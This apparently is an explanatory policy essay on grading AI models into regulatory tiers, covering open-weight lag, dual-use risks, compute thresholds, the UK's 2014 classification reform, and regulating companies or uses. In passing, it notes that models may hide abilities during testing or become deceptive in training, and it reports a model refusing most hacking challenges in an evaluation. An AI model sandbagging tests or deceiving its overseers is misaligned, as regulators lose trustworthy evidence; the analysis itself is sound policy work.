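Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Users may not need a data centre either. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics cards were matching frontier performance within a year.

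### What a few months can buy

Secrets don't last forever either, and a war plan that stays secret until the war is over has been protected for long enough. A temporary barrier to a dangerous AI capability can also be worthwhile if people use the time. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare.

Suppose defenders repair 10% of the remaining software flaws each month. After *L* months, the share left for attackers is

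0.9^*L*

That is 66% after four months and 35% after ten, so shortening the lag from ten months to four would leave attackers with nearly twice as many flaws.

A security fix protects people only after it reaches their computers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the danger from open models after a wave of serious flaws came to light in October. Lambert's best guess is that patching has sped up, but the people who respond to attacks are under strain.

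The same delay is less useful in biology. Moderna took eleven months to go from the genetic sequence of its COVID-19 vaccine to US authorisation, which was unusually fast but still longer than any current lag in the table.

Another difference is that officials choose when a secret expires, while how long an AI company's restrictions matter depends on its rivals. A regulator could gain some control over how long restrictions matter by also grading open-weight models before their release. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work, so a pause before release is practical, at least for a willing developer.

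### One skill with two uses

An engineer checking a Firefox repair and a criminal looking for the flaw it is meant to fix need much the same skill. Chan and colleagues give an example from chemistry, in which researchers altered a drug-discovery AI model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

A diagnosis, like an AI capability, can help or harm depending on who has it, since a doctor can use it to treat the patient and an employer can use it to the patient's detriment. Critics of data categories emphasise this problem, which hospitals manage by limiting who sees the record. AI companies can likewise limit who uses a capability. OpenAI has verification tiers for security work, and *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) mentions a higher tier that gives access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised hacking model.

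The comparison with health data is weaker on consent. A patient can agree to let a researcher use her record, and she bears most of the risk if the researcher is careless. But the people who would suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic that a model helped cause have no say in who gets access to the model. A company or regulator has to decide for them, knowing little more than the user's identity and stated purpose.

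Chan and colleagues build context into their tiers. They grade biological AI by its capability for misuse, its accessibility, and the possible consequences. Protein design alone is Moderate, but its tier rises when the user can order synthetic DNA, works inside a trusted institution, or lets the system run experiments autonomously. Tools that predict biological risks are between Moderate and High, because someone could find dangerous designs with a tool meant to flag them. Chan and colleagues call the tiers a heuristic and haven't validated them as a scoring system.

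This fits how harm happens better than grading capability alone. But because accessibility counts toward the tier, restricting access could lower a model's tier, which is the usual problem with sorting by risk. It would be safer to set the tier by capability and consequence, and let the setting determine who may use the model and with which tools. Developers don't seem to match access to hazard. Chan and colleagues cite a study of 57 leading biological tools, which found that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open-source and that a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with its accessibility.

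### Reading a document and inferring an ability

An official can read a whole memo before classifying it, but a tester sees only what an AI model does in the situations the tester thought to try. Even a clear score can mislead. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of a set of hacking challenges, but it refused 90.6% of the attempts, so it apparently solved nearly everything it did not refuse.

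Biological tests can give conflicting results. Chan and colleagues report one study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The virology laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant improvement overall. Regulators who relied on different studies could easily choose different tiers. Cryptography can't resolve such conflicts, because it could let a developer prove that a model got a certain score without revealing the weights, but not that the model lacks a dangerous skill.

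Classifying documents also takes more judgement than the contrast with AI implies. An official who has read a memo must still estimate how much damage its release would do, and reviewers often disagree with the label.

Laboratory biosafety is a better precedent for grading something poorly understood. In February 2020, when nobody knew how deadly COVID-19 was, the World Health Organization advised laboratories to do routine diagnostic work at the equivalent of BSL-2 but to use BSL-3 for growing the virus. This gave scientists a usable rule, based on the work they planned to do, before they had good evidence. However, a laboratory can keep a virus contained while the evidence improves and tighten its precautions later. The developer of a closed model can do much the same. Publishing the weights removes that option, so publication should require stronger evidence of safety beforehand.

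### What tiers would have to do differently

Models improve with better tools, and tests can miss abilities they already have, so testers should date each tier they assign and repeat the tests. For a similar reason, some statisticians set an expiry date when they judge health records to be anonymous. An AI label could also state the test conditions, for example that a model stayed below a hacking threshold with a given set of tools and up to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability across a range of budgets instead of as a single score. Testers would then retest a model before its label expired if it went through a major round of training or if a new tool greatly improved similar models.

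Dual-use skills are a reason to grade access. A model that finds software flaws can be used for both attack and defence, so retesting won't show which one it is for. Separate versions for vetted and ordinary users, such as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, handle this better than retesting.

Neither remedy helps much once an equally capable model is free to download, because attackers can use it instead. For hacking, tiers can still allow time for repairs. For biological weapons, where a delay of a few months may achieve little, tiers that leave out open-weight releases would fail at their main purpose. Some protection would then have to come from controls that work whichever model someone uses, such as checks by companies that make synthetic DNA. Chan and colleagues want these companies to screen sequences for what they do as well as for resemblance to known threats, and to look for dangerous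 sequences that a customer has split across several orders.

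## Do more tiers reduce overbroad and underinclusive coverage?

More tiers can match safeguards more closely to each AI model's hazard, but they also give evaluators more boundaries to get wrong, and every tier takes work to run. A calculation with invented figures shows how these effects might balance.

Suppose hazards range evenly from 0 to 1, so there are as many models with a hazard near 0.1 as near 0.9. A regulator divides the scale into *n* equal tiers. Every model in a tier gets the same safeguards, and their strictness equals the hazard at the tier's midpoint. The mismatch is the gap between a model's hazard and the strictness of its safeguards. A tier is 1/*n* wide, so a correctly placed model is at most 1/(2*n*) from the midpoint, and on average half that:

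average mismatch = 1/(4*n*)

With one tier, all models get the same safeguards and the average mismatch is 0.25. A single threshold creates two tiers and halves the mismatch.

Now suppose evaluators put a share *p* of the models one tier too high or too low. The neighbouring tier's safeguards are a full tier-width from the right ones, so a misplaced model has an average mismatch of 1/*n*, four times that of a correctly placed one. The overall average becomes

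(1 − *p*) × 1/(4*n*) + *p* × 1/*n* = (1 + 3*p*)/(4*n*)

Narrow tiers are harder to tell apart, so suppose evaluators misplace 5% of models when there are two tiers and 30% when there are four. Suppose also that each tier adds an administrative burden of 0.02, in the same units as mismatch, from writing tests, training staff and hearing appeals.

| | One tier | Two tiers | Four tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
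| Models in the wrong tier | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Average mismatch | 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.119 |
| Mismatch plus running costs | 0.27 | 0.184 | 0.199 |

Four tiers have the smallest mismatch even though evaluators misplace nearly a third of the models, because being off by one narrow tier is a small mistake. Once running costs are included, two tiers are the better choice. But four tiers would be the best choice if evaluators misplaced fewer than about 22% of models, and three tiers would beat two if they misplaced fewer than about 16%. A regulator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the error rate and the cost of running each tier to choose the number of tiers.

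The formula overstates the harm from mistakes by assuming that evaluators are equally likely to misplace any model. Real mistakes probably cluster near the boundaries between tiers, where they matter least. With two tiers, for example, a model with a hazard of exactly 0.5 is 0.25 away from either tier's safeguards, so both tiers fit it equally well. The formula also assumes that no mistake exceeds one tier, which understates the harm when a model hides its abilities during testing and could end up several tiers too low.

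### When missing a hazard costs more

So far, a point of missing protection has counted the same as a point of unneeded protection. Suppose missing protection counts ten times as much, because an epidemic is far worse than a slow approval process. Evaluators still make the same errors, half of them too high and half too low.

| Total cost, including running costs | One tier | Two tiers | Four tiers |
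|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at each tier's midpoint | 1.40 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Safeguards near the top of each tier | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

With safeguards set at each tier's midpoint, four tiers now do best, because the running costs are small compared with the harm from missed hazards. But midpoint safeguards no longer make sense, because they leave half the models in each tier with too little protection. Making a tier's safeguards slightly stricter adds 1 unit of loss for every model that already had enough protection and removes 10 for every model that didn't. Tightening therefore reduces the total loss until ten-elevenths of the tier's models have enough protection. The second row shows the results with safeguards set at that level.

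Two tiers again perform best in that row, and even one strict tier does better than four tiers with midpoint safeguards. When missing a hazard is very harmful, the strictness of each tier can matter more than the number of tiers. Anthropic similarly extended the safeguards for Claude Mythos 5.1, even though it kept the model below its higher biological threshold.

### Britain's move from six markings to three

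Hazards are unlikely to be spread as evenly as the calculation assumes. When the UK government redesigned its secrecy markings, it expected the lowest of its new tiers to cover 90% of government business.

Until April 2014, British officials chose from six markings: Unclassified, Protect, Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The new system kept Secret and Top Secret and replaced the other four with Official, according to *New Government Security Classification Scheme goes live*, by the defence trade association ADS.

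*Radical overhaul for Whitehall security*, a UK government press release from October 2013, gave the reasons for using fewer tiers. Francis Maude, the minister in charge, complained of "a tendency to over mark documents". The government expected fewer markings to make decisions more consistent and reduce the scope for error, and it hoped to buy standard computer systems instead of costly bespoke ones. It was betting that fewer errors and lower running costs would make up for having fewer tiers.

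The civil liberties group Statewatch asked whether officials would move Confidential and Restricted papers up to Secret after Britain merged its tiers, because the country still had treaty obligations to NATO and the EU, which used the old levels. Merging tiers to reduce overclassification could therefore increase it for documents near the new boundary.

The new bottom tier also had to cover information of very different sensitivity. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), the loss of Official information usually has little or no effect, but in exceptional circumstances it could threaten someone's life. From the start, officials could add "Sensitive" to an Official marking. They can now also add handling instructions such as "Recipients only", along with descriptors, codewords and national caveats. According to the UK government's *Procurement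 Policy Note*, the standard list dates from 2023, and government organisations may also define their own markings.

Britain therefore kept three tiers but brought back finer distinctions within them through handling instructions. These instructions limit who may see a document or how they may share it, without changing its tier or adding technical protection. This approach resembles grading users' access to a single AI model. It keeps the number of tiers small, but an official who must choose among a dozen extra markings may not find the system much simpler.

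It is unclear whether the reform reduced errors. The National Audit Office's *Protecting information across government* (2016) reported that the Cabinet Office had not routinely collected data on how well departments managed information risks until October 2015, eighteen months after the change. In 2014–15, the 17 largest departments recorded 14 incidents that they considered reportable to the data protection regulator and 8,981 that they didn't, but five of them recorded none at all, and auditors couldn't tell how serious the 8,981 were. Even good figures on leaks would not have measured how many harmless documents officials still marked Secret.

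Later breaches aren't clear evidence of too few tiers. The Cabinet Office's *Information Security Review 2023 Final Report* (2025) looked for common causes after several breaches in the summer of 2023. It found that staff had exported sensitive data to spreadsheets, emailed the wrong people and published files with hidden personal data. A fourth tier would have done little to prevent a misaddressed email. The reviewers wanted stronger technical controls for Official information, which would improve the safeguards within a tier without adding another.

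### How many models are above the compute lines?

Models are easier to classify by training compute than by expected damage, but a fixed compute threshold puts more models in the upper tier every year. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. It found another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out. The list stops at models from mid-2025, so the total is now higher.

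*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 77 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 51 to 119. Its median for 10²⁶, the threshold in California and New York, is 24, with a range of 12 to 38. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. Both date from the spring of 2025.

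Each extra model needs somebody to check it. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to the most advanced models. The unit responsible had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If developers offered all 77 models in Europe, the unit would have about two models per employee. The real ratio could be lower, because some models aren't sold in Europe, or higher, because some companies modify existing models enough to take on duties of their own. A new tier with its own tests would need some of the same few staff.

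A threshold that moved with the frontier would keep the workload steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that in each year from 2025 to 2028, developers will release 14 to 16 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. But a model of a given size would then fall outside the upper tier once developers had trained sufficiently larger ones, even if it was just as hazardous as before.

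*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three fixed thresholds for training compute, as of early that year. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, above the frontier, would cover only models with new abilities that are hard to predict. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be at the frontier, where some models might already be dangerous. The most cautious option, 10²⁴ FLOP, could burden harmless models.

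Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a model is above a compute threshold. When a developer doesn't disclose enough about a model's training, Epoch AI often estimates the compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. A model estimated at 10²⁵ operations could easily have taken 4.5 × 10²⁴ or 2.2 × 10²⁵. The developer knows the real figure, so the law can still work, but journalists and researchers can't easily check whether a company has wrongly treated its model as outside the law's coverage.

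### Capable models below the lines

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that compute is strongly correlated with capability for a given type of model. A high compute threshold automatically exempts most small developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is less closely correlated with capability across different types of model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024 that reasoned at length before answering and outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. Epoch AI thinks both small models were probably trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, which would put them below the EU's threshold and California's higher one.

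Caputo (2025) connects this problem to a change in how developers improve their models. When most progress came from larger pre-training runs, a regulator could roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it. Caputo saw increasing evidence that this period was ending.

Finer tiers can reduce overbroad and underinclusive coverage when the measure roughly tracks hazard, but when the proxy is wrong, they sort models more precisely by something other than hazard. For example, adding a compute tier at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not have covered o1-mini, and one at 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered it only along with many weaker models.

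### Covering the company instead of the model

A regulator could impose duties on large developers, on risky uses, or on everyone through a general duty of care, instead of ranking models. Four hypothetical cases show how these approaches differ from a compute threshold.

| Case | Compute above 10²⁶ | Developer spends over $1 billion a year | Listed high-risk use | General duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
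| A small French tutor from a very large AI company | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered, but few precautions needed |
| A university's small model of dangerous viruses | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A huge unreleased model that designs its successor | Covered, unless the law exempts unreleased models | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A small company's model that ranks job applicants | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

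Ball and Ramakrishnan favour regulating large developers, an approach they call entity-based regulation. In their example, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They expected a small number of companies to be at the frontier, five to ten of them in the United States.

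They compare AI companies with banks. A drug company can do little to make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so regulators watch the whole bank. An AI company can likewise create danger without training a hazardous new model. Tiers for models would not cover a spy stealing an important algorithm, or an employee sabotaging the software that monitors the company's models.

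If the rules cover the company, it also matters less whether a modified model counts as a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any model it was training, storing or using, and report major changes in between. Under the EU's rules, lawyers may have to work out whether a modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The best argument for the proposal may be that it doesn't discourage testing. A law that applies only to models with a dangerous capability gives developers a reason not to look for one. Under a spending test, a developer has the same legal duties whatever it finds. The spending test also treats well-funded start-ups more sensibly than California's test does. It would cover a company that spent $2 billion of its investors' money on AI research but earned only $200 million, while California would exempt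 that company from the duties of a large developer.

A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit they have no "very good answer" for regulating developers behind the frontier once dangerous abilities spread to them, but argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight. This gap matters more now that open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, since someone who adapts a downloaded model may spend almost nothing.

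A spending test is also overbroad if every model from a large company gets the same treatment. Someone would still have to decide which of the company's models need outside testing or tighter security, which means sorting its models into tiers. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for mixtures, such as a law that applies to the whole company once it has trained one model with 10²⁶ operations. California's law, which combines compute with company size, is close to this.

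According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A developer could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body could update its rules faster than Congress could, but it would still need to define "frontier developer", and developers outside that definition would have no duties under its rules.

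### Covering the use

Regulating uses places duties on the activities that hurt people, which is close to Solove's argument for regulating harmful uses of data. A bank that unfairly refuses loans does the same damage whether its model is small or huge. Under this approach, developers can experiment freely, and a company that uses a powerful model to write menus has no extra paperwork.

Laws that regulate how AI is used can cover a great deal. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, banking, healthcare and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a firm advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad. An employer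 who used a chatbot to draft the job description might have needed an assessment too.

This is one bill, and critics of the approach chose it. Better drafting could avoid some of the problem, but exemptions like those in the EU's AI Act create new boundaries that developers can misjudge or exploit.

Better drafting can't fix underinclusive coverage as easily as overbroad coverage. Users can hide a dangerous purpose, and a model may become deceptive during training, before anyone uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users usually can't detect such a flaw and may be harmed by it.

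### Rules, standards and the number of cases

The duty of care in the table's last column is a standard, like an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed, whereas a fixed speed limit is a rule. Kaplow, who compared the costs of rules and standards, warned against assuming that rules must be crude. Lawmakers can set different speed limits for rain, darkness and school zones, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. Adding tiers is one way to make a rule more detailed, and the extra detail is worth more when people will apply the rule many times.

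Few models are near the frontier, which strengthens the case for standards. Suppose a detailed set of tiers costs $20 million more to develop than a general duty, and saves $500,000 in legal and expert work each time someone applies it. Even if the tiers cause no extra errors, they pay for themselves only after

$20 million / $500,000 = 40 models

At 15 models a year, a new tier would take two years and eight months to save as much as it cost. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, it would fall to a sixteenth over that time, and a compute-based tier might be out of date before its savings covered its cost. Savings would add up faster across the thousands of smaller models that companies adapt every year, even if the saving per model were small.

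A standard can in principle take account of everything known about a model, including its tools, its users and the company's security. But its coverage depends on who applies it. US officials classify secrets by a standard, and reviewers have disagreed with many of their labels. A developer that can't predict what a court will call reasonable may withhold a harmless model, while a more reckless developer releases a dangerous one.

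The EU combines the two approaches by letting developers challenge the compute-based presumption. A simple rule settles most cases, and officials argue about the rest. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a definition based on relevant capabilities and update it as AI advances. Such a definition could follow hazard more closely than compute does, but only if the centre's tests were accurate.

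### What nobody has measured

No one seems to have published an error rate for any AI tier system, whether a company or a government runs it, so every value of *p* in the calculation is a guess. Regulators also lack good figures for the cost of running a tier and for how hazards are distributed among models. Britain's experience doesn't help, because no one seems to have compared how often officials chose the wrong marking before and after 2014.

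Researchers could start by having two teams grade the same models without seeing each other's results. In a two-tier system, if each team is wrong about a share *p* of the models and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about

2*p*(1 − *p*)

of them. Disagreement on 9.5% of models would suggest that each team is wrong about 5%. The true rate could be higher, because two teams that used the same weak tests would make many of the same mistakes without disagreeing.

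The small number of frontier models limits what a single year of such checks could show. Even if perfect reviewers found no mistakes among 15 models, the true error rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Reviewers could learn faster by regrading older models with newer tools and checking how many had been placed in too low a tier.

Comparing tiers with actual harm is even harder. If nobody has used a model in the highest tier to build a weapon, evaluators may have overestimated the danger, or the safeguards may have worked.
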